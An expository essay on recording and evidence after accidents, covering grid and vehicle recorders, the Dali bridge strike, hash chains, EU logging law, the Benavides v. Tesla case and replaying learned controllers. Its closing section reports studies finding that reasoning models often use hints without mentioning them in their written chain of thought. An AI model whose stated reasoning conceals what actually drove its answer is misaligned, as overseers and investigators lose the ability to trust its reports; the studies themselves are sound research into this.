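NERC has had to deal with these problems across North America. When it proposed an earlier version of its recording standard, PRC-002, it said the standard responded to two recommendations from the investigation of the August 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada.

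*Normes de fiabilité et leur annexe Québec* (2026), a filing by Quebec's grid reliability coordinator (Coordonnateur de la fiabilité), contains the text of PRC-002-5, the current version of the standard. At selected substations, equipment owners must record each time a breaker opens or closes. They must also record the voltages and currents during a fault, including at least two cycles (about 33 milliseconds at 60 hertz) from before the trigger. For certain large generators and important lines, they must record slower changes continuously.

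NERC's *Disturbance Monitoring and Reporting Requirements for Inverter-Based Resources* (PRC-028-1), a newer standard, covers solar, wind and battery plants. These plants connect to the grid through inverters, electronic converters whose software can disconnect the plant within milliseconds.

| Requirement | PRC-002-5 | PRC-028-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock accuracy | ±2 ms | ±1 ms, or ±100 ms for individual inverters and turbines |
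| Fault readings per cycle | 16 | 64 |
| Usual minimum length of a fault record | 30 cycles (0.5 s) | 2 s |
| Continuous record | 30 values a second | 60 values a second |
| Data retrievable for | 10 days | 20 days |
| Delivery after a request | 30 days | 15 days |

Two clocks that meet PRC-002 can differ by 4 milliseconds, which is close enough to put relays A and B in the right order. The clocks of two wind turbines can differ by 200 milliseconds, so their logs often can't show which turbine disconnected first.

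PRC-028 also requires fault codes, which record why the software disconnected. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard PRC-028-1* (2024) cites several disturbances that showed the need for better records at these plants. In one, during California's Blue Cut fire in 2016, about 1,200 megawatts of solar generation dropped off the grid, much of it because inverters had miscalculated the frequency. A record of breaker positions would have shown that the plants disconnected but not that their software had made a mistake.

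FERC (2025) approved both standards. PRC-028 took effect on 1 April 2025 with phased compliance dates, as Ianni explains in *PRC-028 & PRC-029 IPs and Data Submittals*. Units that were already running must record fault codes only if they can, so investigators will lack these codes at some older plants for years.

Neither standard requires the record to include set points or software versions, so investigators have to get them from the owner's files. The retention periods are also short. Under PRC-002 the data need only be retrievable for ten days, so an owner has to save them long before the 120-day deadline for its analysis. If a recorder breaks, the owner has 90 days to repair it or submit a plan to repair it, and a fault during that time may leave no record. Missing fault records hampered the investigation of the 2025 Iberian blackout.

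### Recorders in aircraft, ships, trains and cars

Vehicles have the additional problem that a crash may destroy the evidence, so many carry dedicated recorders.

| Recorder | What it captures | How long it keeps it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight data | Flight path, controls, control surfaces, autopilot modes | 25 hours of operation | Software version, the rule behind a command |
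| Cockpit voice | Speech and other sounds | 25 hours on new airliners | Silent actions |
| Ship | Bridge sound, navigation and engine data | At least 30 days | Engine room's side of phone calls |
| European train control | Data from the train control system | Depends on other rules | Equipment outside that system |
| Automated driving | Handovers, emergency manoeuvres, software version | Until newer events replace it | Camera images |

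The flight data recorder keeps the most thorough record. The American rule, eCFR's *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*, requires airliners built after 19 August 2002 to record 88 measurements. The pilots' control inputs are recorded separately from the positions of the control surfaces, so investigators can see whether the aircraft responded as the pilots commanded. The recorder also stores the autopilot's mode and, where the aircraft has a source for them, the height, speed and heading that the pilots selected. Newer Boeing 737s must record three extra measurements of the rudder system. Rudder faults caused two 737 crashes in the 1990s, and the recorders of the time captured too little to show this clearly.

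Sound helps show what a crew noticed and understood. American cockpit voice recorders previously had to keep two hours of it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cockpit Voice Recorders Must Retain 25 Hours of Data* (2026). That is enough for a crash, which stops the recording, but often not when an aircraft lands safely and the recorder keeps running. When an Alaska Airlines 737 lost a door plug in January 2024, nobody switched off the recorder in time, and it overwrote the sound of the event. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) extended the period to 25 hours for airliners with at least 30 seats built since 16 May 2025, and for some other aircraft built from February 2027.

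The European Train Control System automatically brakes a train that exceeds its permitted speed or distance, and sends messages to a recorder on the train that is specified for legal use. *FIS Juridical Recording* (2023), from the EU's railway agency, ERA, defines the format and content of these messages and lists the events that trigger them. Europe's Rail's *Solution proposals for onboard modularity CR* (2026) includes the specification among the technical rules annexed to an EU regulation, and proposes extending it to trains whose equipment shares an Ethernet network.

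A format agreed in advance lets a court in one country interpret data from a train built in another. An earlier version, UNISIG's *FFFIS JR-Downloading tool* (2023), also standardised the plug and protocol for downloading data from the recorder. The messages describe what the train control system received and commanded, but investigators also need to know how the train responded. If the system orders emergency braking on wet rails, they need the train's speed over the next few seconds to know how well the brakes worked. Software that drives the train is a separate system with its own recording specification, ERA's *ATO-OB / Recording-Monitoring devices FFFIS Application Layer* (2024).

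A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires cars to log when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, or begins an emergency manoeuvre. Each entry includes the time, and also the software version, which flight recorders don't have to record. The log is useful for establishing whether the driver or the system was in control. It doesn't have to include what the cameras detected, so investigators may not be able to tell from it why a car failed to brake for a pedestrian.

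### The Dali

On 26 March 2024, the container ship Dali lost power while leaving Baltimore and hit a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. Much of the bridge fell into the river, killing six road workers. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its final report, *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge*, in 2025.

| Time (am) | On the ship | Ship's recorder |
|---|---|---|
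| 1:25:00 | A breaker opens and low-voltage power fails | Sound and sensor data |
| 1:25:03 | Steering pumps and most lights are off | Sensor data stop |
| 1:25:08 | The main engine shuts down | Sound only |
| 1:25:58 | An electrician closes the breakers by hand, restoring power | Sensor data resume |
| 1:26:10 | The emergency generator connects | Sound and sensor data |
| 1:27:04 | Power fails again | Sound and sensor data |
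| 1:27:36 | The electrician restores low-voltage power through a second transformer | Sound and sensor data |
| 1:29:09 | The ship hits the bridge | Sound and sensor data |

The recorder had a battery for the bridge microphones but none for the unit that stored sensor data. International rules require it to keep recording sound for two hours after a power failure, but not sensor data. Several navigation systems had backup power and kept producing data during the 55-second gap, but the recorder did not store it. Investigators recovered the ship's position, speed and heading from its automatic radio broadcasts, and they also had data from its alarm system, engine and switchboard.

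Orders on the bridge were poor evidence of what the ship did. Just after the first blackout, the helmsman and second mate told the pilot that the ship still had steering, and the helmsman then turned the helm hard to port. The rudder could not move because none of its pumps had power. Later the pilot ordered full power from the bow thruster, a propeller near the front that pushes the ship sideways. An officer turned the knob, but the thruster's supporting pumps had shut down in the first blackout.

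The first breaker opened because of a loose wire, whose label was positioned so that the wire could not go fully into its connector. The wire was part of a circuit that held the breaker closed only while the circuit had voltage, so the bad connection opened the breaker just as a power failure would have. The main engine then stopped automatically because its cooling pump had lost power. The NTSB found that this shutdown complied with the standards in force when the ship was built but endangered the ship, much as engine shutdowns had endangered the Viking Sky.

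The electronic records showed that the breaker had opened, but not that a wire was loose. Investigators tested the breaker repeatedly in April, and it often worked normally. The ship lost power in the same way on 12 April and again on 29 April, when engineers traced the fault to the wire. They might never have found the loose wire if the ship had sunk.

The second blackout was easier to explain. The crew were using a pump meant for flushing the pipes to supply fuel to two generators, and the pump didn't restart when power returned. The same problem had caused a blackout in port the day before. A review like the one Salem had to introduce might have found the problem before the ship sailed.

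NTSB also considered what would have happened if the crew had not set the transformer breakers to manual. In automatic mode, the ship would have switched to its other transformer and restored low-voltage power within 10 seconds instead of 58. The ship covered roughly 220 metres in those extra 48 seconds, and its bow had been about 975 metres from the bridge when the power failed. But the engine stopped after eight seconds, so it might have shut down even in automatic mode, and the crew had to restart it by hand. The evidence supports little more than NTSB's conclusion that the crew would have had more time to recover.

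Although the recorder complied with the international standards, it also caused trouble after the accident. It had captured only the bridge side of telephone calls, so investigators could not hear the engine room's replies. It also mixed several microphones into shared channels, and alarms drowned out some of the conversation. Investigators could extract only about 36 hours of data on board. To get the rest, they took the memory to the maker's office in Texas, where the full download took 36 hours. Six hours of sound came out as 2,160 files.

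The NTSB asked the US Coast Guard to propose stricter rules for ships' data recorders to the International Maritime Organization. Recorders would have to store data from any required system that still has power in a blackout, record communications from the engine room to the bridge, and keep the audio from each microphone separable. Their software would have to be practical to use and export data in open formats. The NTSB also asked the American National Standards Institute to seek the same changes to the international technical standard.

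Changes to recording requirements may take a long time. The NTSB first recommended recorders for large ships in 1976, and the first international requirement took effect in 2002. After the cargo ship El Faro sank in 2015, the NTSB asked for recordings of both sides of bridge telephone calls. The Coast Guard made a proposal in 2019, but the standard still doesn't require these recordings.

The NTSB also recommended that the ship's operator, Synergy, keep the breakers in automatic mode, stop using the flushing pump for the generators, and remove the engine shutdown on similar ships. The loose wire started the accident, but a record of the ship alone could not have explained why six people died. The NTSB found that the bridge's owner had never assessed the risk of a ship strike, which was almost 30 times the accepted threshold for a bridge of that importance. Nobody had warned the road workers,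 although police had stopped the traffic.

### A sample record for the pump room

In the first pump-room case, a superintendent falsely reported that a contractor had replaced a dead alarm, and the door then closed without warning on a technician. A good record of that closing might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Clock | Universal time, 3 milliseconds slow at the last check |
| Water level | Sensors A and B reach 200 mm at 02:14:07.0. Ten readings a second from 02:04 |
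| Bypass | Chief engineer bypassed sensor C on Monday, until Friday. The logic treats it as reporting no danger |
| Rule | Version 3.2: when two sensors reach the set point, sound the alarm, wait, then close the door |
| Set points | 200 mm and 30 seconds |
| Commands | "Alarm on" at 02:14:07.0, "close door" at 02:14:37.0 |
| Equipment | Microphone in the room detects no alarm. Door starts to move at 02:14:37.2 and is shut at 02:14:43.0 |
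| Display | Bridge panel reads "Pump room flooding, alarm on" from 02:14:07.1 |
| People | Technician enters at 02:01 and does not leave. Officer on the bridge acknowledges the message at 02:14:15 |
| Maintenance | Alarm failed a test two days earlier. Superintendent then reported a replacement. No further test |
| Aftermath | Water at 380 mm when the door shuts, rising 5 mm a second. Door sill at 400 mm |

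The water would have reached the sill at 02:14:47, four seconds after the door shut. Closing the door was therefore correct, and the company could not have extended the 30-second delay much without letting water into the passage. If drills show that a technician needs 20 seconds to get out, a working alarm would probably have saved this technician.

From the commands alone, investigators would have concluded that the alarm sounded for 30 seconds and the technician ignored it. The microphone costs very little and prevents that mistake. The bridge panel had the same weakness as the light at Three Mile Island. It showed the alarm as sounding based only on the command, so the officer had no reason to think that the technician hadn't heard it.

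The maintenance entry shows that nobody tested the alarm after its supposed replacement, so the chief engineer will have to explain why. The entry doesn't show that the superintendent lied. Investigators would discover that only by asking the contractor, who has no record of visiting the ship.

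## Who keeps the record, who may read it, and how tampering shows

In the pump-room case, the shipping company would hold the record of the fatal closing, and the superintendent who lied about the alarm might be able to edit the maintenance log before investigators arrived. How far they could rely on the log depends on four properties:

- Integrity: the entries have not changed since someone first wrote them, or any change would show.
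- Completeness: the log contains everything it should.
- Custody: who holds the log, and could therefore lose, alter or destroy it.
- Access: who may read the log, and whether they have the tools to do so.

A log can have some of these properties without the others. If the company keeps a perfect log in its own safe and refuses to release it, the technician's family learns nothing from it.

### Hash chains

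A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits, called a hash. The same data always produce the same hash, but changing even one letter produces a very different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash. Someone who has kept only the hash of a file can therefore check years later whether the file has changed.

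In a hash chain, each hash covers one log entry and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ record i)

The symbol ‖ means joining the two pieces of data end to end. Suppose the chief engineer's entry "alarm failed test" is record 500 in a log of 1,000, and the superintendent changes "failed" to "passed". The entry no longer matches h(500). If the superintendent recalculates h(500), then h(501) no longer matches, because the logger calculated it from the old h(500). Recalculating h(501) causes the same mismatch at h(502), and so on to the end of the log.

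A forger can get around this by recalculating all 501 hashes, which takes an ordinary computer less than a second. The new chain is consistent, but its last hash differs from the old h(1,000). If the ship's insurer received the old h(1,000) the night before, comparing the two exposes the forgery. The protection therefore comes from the copy held elsewhere, and because the hashes are chained, a 32-byte copy is enough to check the whole log.

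### Hash trees

To check record 500 against h(1,000), the insurer would need h(499), record 500 and all 500 later records. In a log of a million entries, this could be slow and would reveal many records unrelated to the alarm. A hash tree, which the computer scientist Ralph Merkle devised in 1979, avoids both problems. The logger hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It then pairs and hashes the results in the same way until only one hash, the root, is left.

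If a log holds four records, A to D, the company can prove that C is one of them by supplying C, the hash of D, and the joint hash of A and B. The insurer hashes C, joins the result to the hash of D and hashes the pair, then joins that result to the joint hash of A and B and hashes again. If the final hash equals the root that the insurer already holds, C is genuine.

Each round of pairing halves the number of hashes. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, 20 rounds are enough for a million records, and the proof needs only about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The company can show the insurer one maintenance entry and keep the rest private. But an outsider could guess a short entry such as "passed" and check the guess against its hash. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing it prevents this.

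### What hashes cannot prove

A hash cannot show that a record was true when someone wrote it. The superintendent's message about the new alarm was false, and a hash chain would preserve it unchanged. It would also preserve wrong readings from a faulty sensor.

A hash also cannot show that every event was recorded. If a technician unplugs the logger for ten minutes, the next entry links to the last one before the gap. Designers can make gaps visible by having the logger write an entry every second even when nothing happens, so ten missing minutes appear as 600 missing entries. But a power failure leaves the same gap as a deliberate disconnection.

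Cutting off the end of a log is even easier. If someone deletes the last 50 of 1,000 records, the first 950 still form a valid chain, and only someone who holds a later hash can detect the deletion. Suppose the ship sends its latest hash ashore every midnight, and the door closes on the technician at 02:14. The company could rewrite every record since midnight, including those of the accident, before the next hash is sent. The logger should therefore also send a hash as soon as an automatic safety action happens. That hash would reveal that records were missing, but nobody could recover their contents from it.

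### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, will require many new machines to keep records about their own software. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a guide from the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA. The regulation excludes machinery on seagoing ships, most vehicles and high-voltage switchgear, so it does not cover the ship's pump room. It would probably cover the automatic door that crushed an electrician's hand at the waterworks if the maker sold the door after that date.

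A machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely, and show this information at any time in an easily accessible form. It must collect evidence of any intervention in its software or settings, legitimate or not. It must log data on interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded since its sale, and keep this log for five years after each upload. A machine with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" must also record data about its safety decisions and keep that data for one year.

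These duties fill a gap in the North American grid standards, which don't require records to include software versions or set points. The waterworks had cut the door's warning from 30 seconds to five. The new rules would have required the controller to keep evidence of that change. The maker would probably also have had to prevent the five-second setting, because the regulation forbids setting changes that could create a hazard, whether an operator or the machine makes them.

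The regulation requires critical software and data to be adequately protected against corruption, but it does not require hashes or an outside copy. The log must be kept for only five years after the upload. If a company installs a version in 2027 and is still using it in 2033, the machine must still identify the version but may have deleted the log of its installation. It is also unclear whether a learned controller counts as self-evolving if its maker froze the weights before delivery.

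### What the logs leave an injured person

Both logs exist "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine with the safety requirements in response to a reasoned request from a national authority. The regulation gives the electrician no right to see them, because she is not such an authority.

It is less clear whether "exclusively" also keeps the logs out of court. On a strict reading, nobody may use them for anything except showing an authority that the machine conforms. On a narrower reading, the word limits only the purpose for which makers must provide the logs, and a court can order their disclosure as it could for any other document. The narrower reading seems better because the word appears in a list of design requirements that doesn't deal with lawsuits, but a maker's lawyers will argue for the strict one.

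Even if the electrician wins that argument, she may not get the data. The regulation does not specify who holds the logs. If they are stored only in the controller at the waterworks, the maker can truthfully reply that it has nothing to disclose. The EU's product liability directive gives her three years to sue, but the controller may delete its decision data after one, so her lawyer would need to write to both companies soon after the accident and demand that they preserve the data.

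The logs could still help her indirectly. If an authority examines them and finds that the machine failed to meet a mandatory safety rule, she can use that finding to have a court presume the machine was defective. This works only if an official asks for the logs before the year is up and then shares the result.

### The AI Act and critical infrastructure

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets stricter rules for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The preamble's examples are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in data centres.

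*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, redefined "safety component". A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A learned controller that shuts off a town's pumps when it detects a burst main is a safety component. Software that only moves pumping to the hours when electricity is cheap is not, unless its failure would endanger people or property. Since the maker states the intended purpose, it has some room to describe a borderline system as optimisation, although the failure test limits this.

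The Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026), a study of AI agents in finance, notes that the logs' purposes under the Act include tracing the system's operation and identifying risks. The maker and the operating organisation must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose or another law requires it.

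| Log | Keeper | Minimum period | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions and safety software versions (Machinery Regulation) | Not specified | Five years after upload | 20 January 2027 |
| Safety decisions of self-evolving machines (Machinery Regulation) | Not specified | One year | 20 January 2027 |
| Events in high-risk AI systems for infrastructure (AI Act) | Maker and operating organisation, each for the logs it controls | Six months | 2 December 2027 |

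The AI Act has no equivalent of the "exclusively" restriction, so its logs are easier to use in a lawsuit. But six months is a short time to keep logs when an injured person is still recovering and doesn't yet have a lawyer.

The Act also requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with stronger oversight for more autonomous systems. Guda and colleagues interpret this to mean that the people assigned to oversight must have real authority to halt the system. When a relay disconnects a line in a twentieth of a second, those people can only switch the system off beforehand or reverse its action afterwards.

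The maker generally has 15 days after learning of a serious incident to report it to the national authority. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. This reporting duty is much narrower for makers that already have equivalent duties under other EU laws. The maker must then investigate. Until it has informed the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This rule protects evidence when the maker has the strongest motive to install a quick fix.

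### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. The amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and the other uses on the same list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Legislators delayed them mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They did not postpone the article on incident reports, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until the later dates.

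Older systems may be exempt for much longer. A maker that sells the first unit of a controller in November 2027 can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. But a private water company could install a controller in 2032 that the Act does not require to keep logs, and run it for twenty years.

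The amendments also changed the Machinery Regulation, because makers of AI safety components for machines had faced both laws and the legislators wanted to remove the overlap. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety interests in standardisation, describes this change as a late proposal that was long contentious. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a French briefing on occupational risks, explains that the Machinery Regulation is now the main framework for such components.

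The European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on logs, oversight, quality management and incident reports. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. The Regulation's January 2027 starting date and existing logging rules are unchanged. The Commission will therefore have to fit the AI Act's logs, which can be used for any purpose, into a regulation whose own logs serve "exclusively" to show conformity. It could settle the electrician's problem by stating that courts may order the disclosure of both kinds of log.

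### Benavides v. Tesla

An American case shows what can happen when the maker holds data that injured people need. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot controlling its steering and speed. He dropped his phone and looked down for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

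According to court records described in Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, the car's computer compiled a "snapshot" of what the car's cameras and software had detected and sent it to Tesla. After Tesla's server confirmed receipt, the car automatically marked its own copy for deletion, which left Tesla with the only copy that anyone could easily read.

About two months later, a police investigator took the car's two control units to a Tesla service centre, at a meeting that a Tesla lawyer had arranged. A technician copied some data for him but told him it was corrupted. The technician later testified he had never switched on the Autopilot unit, which contained the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it. Switching on the unit could start software updates that overwrote the data.

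Benavides's family and Angulo sued, and in May 2023 they began asking Tesla for the crash data. According to the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), Tesla found video from the forward camera and some diagnostic logs, but could not find the snapshot in its index under either the car computer's identifier or the trip's. Tesla concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot, and told the plaintiffs and the court that it had nothing more.

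The police still had the control units, and the plaintiffs obtained them in August 2024. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit. A hacker working for the plaintiffs, known for recovering data from wrecked Teslas, objected that this would destroy the evidence. He worked on a forensic copy instead and within minutes found the snapshot and the confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla then acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along.

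The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data and trying to destroy them. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, one of Tesla's own Autopilot engineers testified that someone at the company had probably acted to delete the central copy. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had acted deliberately. She called its failure negligent and ordered it to pay what the plaintiffs had spent on recovering and testing the data. She refused to declare the car defective as a punishment, partly because the plaintiffs now had everything they needed for the trial. (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* states that the trial judge found "willful" violations in October 2025, but an Electrek report on that finding attributes it to another judge in a separate Florida case.)

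Both sides used the snapshot at the trial. It showed that the car detected the parked vehicle from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116. At 62 miles an hour, a car covers those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot should have warned McGee that the road was ending. Tesla's lawyer argued that a driver who was watching the road would have had time to react. Both could be right, since an attentive driver might have seen the end of the road well before the car detected anything.

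In August 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and the rest to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensation was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million. Someone familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data had probably influenced the verdict.

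Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reported, and Tesla appealed. In July, several outside parties filed briefs in its support:

- The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the judgment or at least cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation. By Electrek's figures, a cap would reduce the total to about $172 million.
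- A legal advocacy group argues in Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that a company should not face punishment for a crash that was mainly the driver's fault.
- The country's largest business lobby opposes the whole verdict. Its case page, U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

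The plaintiffs got the data because the police had kept a damaged computer for more than five years. Nobody had planned this as a safeguard, and the police could not read the computer themselves. If the computer had gone to a scrapyard with the car, the jury might never have seen the snapshot. The confirmation message served the same purpose as a hash held elsewhere, because it was evidence outside Tesla's servers that the company had received the data.

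The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today. Stronger security makes it harder for a thief or forger to get into the car's computer, but it also makes an injured person more dependent on the manufacturer for the data.

### A copy held by a third party

The obvious remedy is for someone other than the maker or the operating organisation to hold a copy. It could be an insurer, a regulator or a specialist company. An accident investigation body is less suitable, because laws often restrict the use of its records in court. The third party could hold three different things:

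| Copy held outside | Reveals later changes | Can replace lost data | What a thief could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest hash | Yes | No | Almost nothing |
| Encrypted record | Yes | Yes, with the key | Little without the key |
| Readable record | Yes | Yes | Everything in it |

Cost is a weak objection to keeping a second copy of most sensor data. If the pump room has three sensors, each producing ten 16-byte readings a second, they produce about 15 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory card. A camera recording at 2 megabits a second would produce nearly 8,000 gigabytes a year, and a company with thousands of cameras could reasonably object to storing all of it twice. It could instead copy only the 20 minutes of video around each automatic safety action, which take up 0.3 gigabytes.

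Keeping the data usable takes more work than storing it. When Guda and colleagues used AI agents to check the identities of a lender's customers, staff could not match the agents' logs to the decisions they concerned. A third party could similarly hold files that nobody can interpret. The operating organisation would have to supply the file formats and the software to read them, and someone would have to test occasionally that the files can still be read.

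Privacy is a more serious concern. Microphones on a ship's bridge record private conversations, and a driver's crash data can reveal where they were going. Workers may fear that an employer or insurer will search the records for reasons to discipline them. Encryption helps if a separate body holds the key and releases it only after an accident. With a hash tree, a court can then see the relevant minutes of a voyage recording and check that they are genuine without opening the rest.

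Makers also worry about trade secrets, since a rival with enough recorded sensor readings and responses could learn to imitate a controller. This is a good reason to withhold the records from competitors, but not from a court, which can restrict who sees them. The third party doesn't need the controller's weights either, because a hash of the weights file is enough to prove later which version was running, provided the maker keeps the file.

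Security is the strongest objection to keeping a readable store of records from power networks and waterworks. The records would show an attacker the set points, the layout of the equipment and which sensors were bypassed that week. A store that served many companies would be an especially attractive target. Sending the data out also requires a connection to the safety system, although companies can use equipment that physically prevents data from travelling inwards.

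These objections to sending out a readable copy of all the data are strong, but they apply much less to a smaller copy. Operating organisations could send out a hash every few minutes, at almost no cost or risk. After each automatic safety action, they could also send an encrypted copy of the data from shortly before and after it. A failure to act when the system should have would not trigger a copy, so the person on duty and the safety regulator would need a way to request one before the machine overwrites the data.

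In the Florida case, a hash alone would have proved that the snapshot existed, but if both Tesla's copy and the car's had been lost, nobody could have reconstructed what the cameras detected. An encrypted copy would have spared the plaintiffs more than a year of searching. It would also have helped Tesla, if its lawyer was right that the data supported its defence.

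## Records of decisions made by learned controllers and AI agents

Investigators can have a complete and genuine record of what a learned controller did and still not know why. In the sample pump-room record, anyone could compare the readings with the written rule and see that the door should have closed. For the learned controller that mistook steam for rising water, the rule entry could only identify a file containing millions of numbers. Nobody can tell from those numbers whether the steam, the dirty lens or something else in the image made the controller close the door.

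### Record, replay and explanation

A record shows what happened, such as which image the camera sent and when the controller ordered the door to close. A replay runs the same model on the same inputs to check whether it gives the same output. An explanation identifies what led to the output well enough to predict what the model would do in other cases.

If the controller again orders the door to close during a replay, investigators know that the command came from the model rather than from a wiring fault or a forged log entry. They can then remove the steam or the lens marks from the image and run the model again. The maker could use this method to test the electrician's claim about the dirty lens. The method isn't perfect, because a model may respond oddly to an edited image that looks unlike anything from a real camera.

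*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explanations that people can test from stories that merely rationalise an outcome. CISA and its partners consider it an open question whether existing software tools for explaining models are adequate for industrial control. *From Features to Actions* (2026) points out that explanations for an AI agent also have to cover a whole sequence of actions and tool calls.

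### What a replay needs

| Item | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model version, with its instructions and settings | An update has replaced the model that acted |
| Inputs as the model received them | The log holds a compressed image that lacks a crucial detail |
| Internal state | The model had stored something from an earlier image |
| Random seeds, the numbers that fix random choices | The agent chooses a different action this time |
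| Tool results | The agent queries a database that has since changed |

Even with all five, a replay can come out differently. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 gives 1,000 when added from left to right, because rounding removes each 4, but 4 + 4 + 1,000 gives 1,010. A server that processes several requests together may add a model's numbers in a different order from one that processes a single request. The difference is usually tiny, but it can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and everything the agent does afterwards may then change. If each step of a 50-step task has a 99% chance of coming out the same, the whole task comes out the same only about 60% of the time.

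*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a design for auditing groups of AI agents, runs replays one at a time on an otherwise idle server, with fixed weights and seeds, to reproduce the recorded actions exactly. An operating organisation that rents its model from another company usually can't do this. In that case, *Audita* repeats the replay many times and reports how much the risk of harm changes and how closely the replays matched the recorded actions. This gives a probability, which is weaker evidence than an exact reproduction.

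In *Governance, Accountability, and Regulatory Compliance of AI-Driven Autonomous Drilling Control Systems*, Hnatushenko, Khomenko and colleagues propose a "drillable black box" for learned controllers on drilling rigs. Every 200 milliseconds it would record the inputs, the chosen action, up to three rejected alternatives, the controller's confidence in each, and any human override. The alternatives show whether the controller was nearly undecided. The recorder would keep only the last 60 seconds unless something unusual triggered permanent storage, since logging every cycle for several weeks would supposedly produce petabytes of data.

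That estimate looks far too high. Three weeks contain about 9 million cycles, so one petabyte would allow 110 megabytes per cycle. At a more plausible 10 kilobytes per cycle, the whole log would be about 90 gigabytes. Hnatushenko and colleagues also note that hours can pass before anyone discovers that a drilling decision damaged the well. A 60-second buffer could easily lose the record of that decision, so it would be better to keep the whole log.

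Logging also has to continue during a network failure. *The Engineer's Duty in the Age of Industrial AI* (2026), an article from the American engineers' association NSPE, warns that many industrial AI systems make decisions on site but depend on a remote cloud service for their limits and logs. A connection that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and the machine may keep acting then without leaving a record.

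### Whether an agent's written reasoning is evidence

Many language models write a chain of thought, a text in which they work towards an answer or action, but this text may not give the model's actual reasons. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites research showing that agents' plans and their stated reasons for using a tool may be plausible justifications that did not determine what they did.

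A chain of thought is called faithful if it states what influenced the answer. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic tested this by adding hints to questions. For example, if a model answered C to a multiple-choice question, the researchers asked again, adding that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If the model switched to A, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the professor. The researchers' summary, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, reports that when hints had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

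The researchers limited their conclusion to tasks that a model can do without a chain of thought. A reader commenting on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* similarly argued that a model can use an obvious hint without writing anything down, but may have to write out its reasoning for a harder problem. The objection is fair, but closing a door in response to a few sensor readings is probably more like using a hint than solving a hard problem.

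*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the experiment to 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint in 41,832 runs. The five kinds of written hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in their chain of thought in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and had little to do with model size. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints that supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 35.5% of false reminders that they had given a particular answer before.

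These percentages depend heavily on the judging method. Young's main judge was another AI model. A second method, which combined keyword searches with a panel of three models, gave 82.6% for the same cases. For the hints about professors, the two methods gave 53.9% and 97.3%. Young's main figure for DeepSeek R1 was 74.8%, almost double the 2025 result, perhaps partly because the hints were more explicit.

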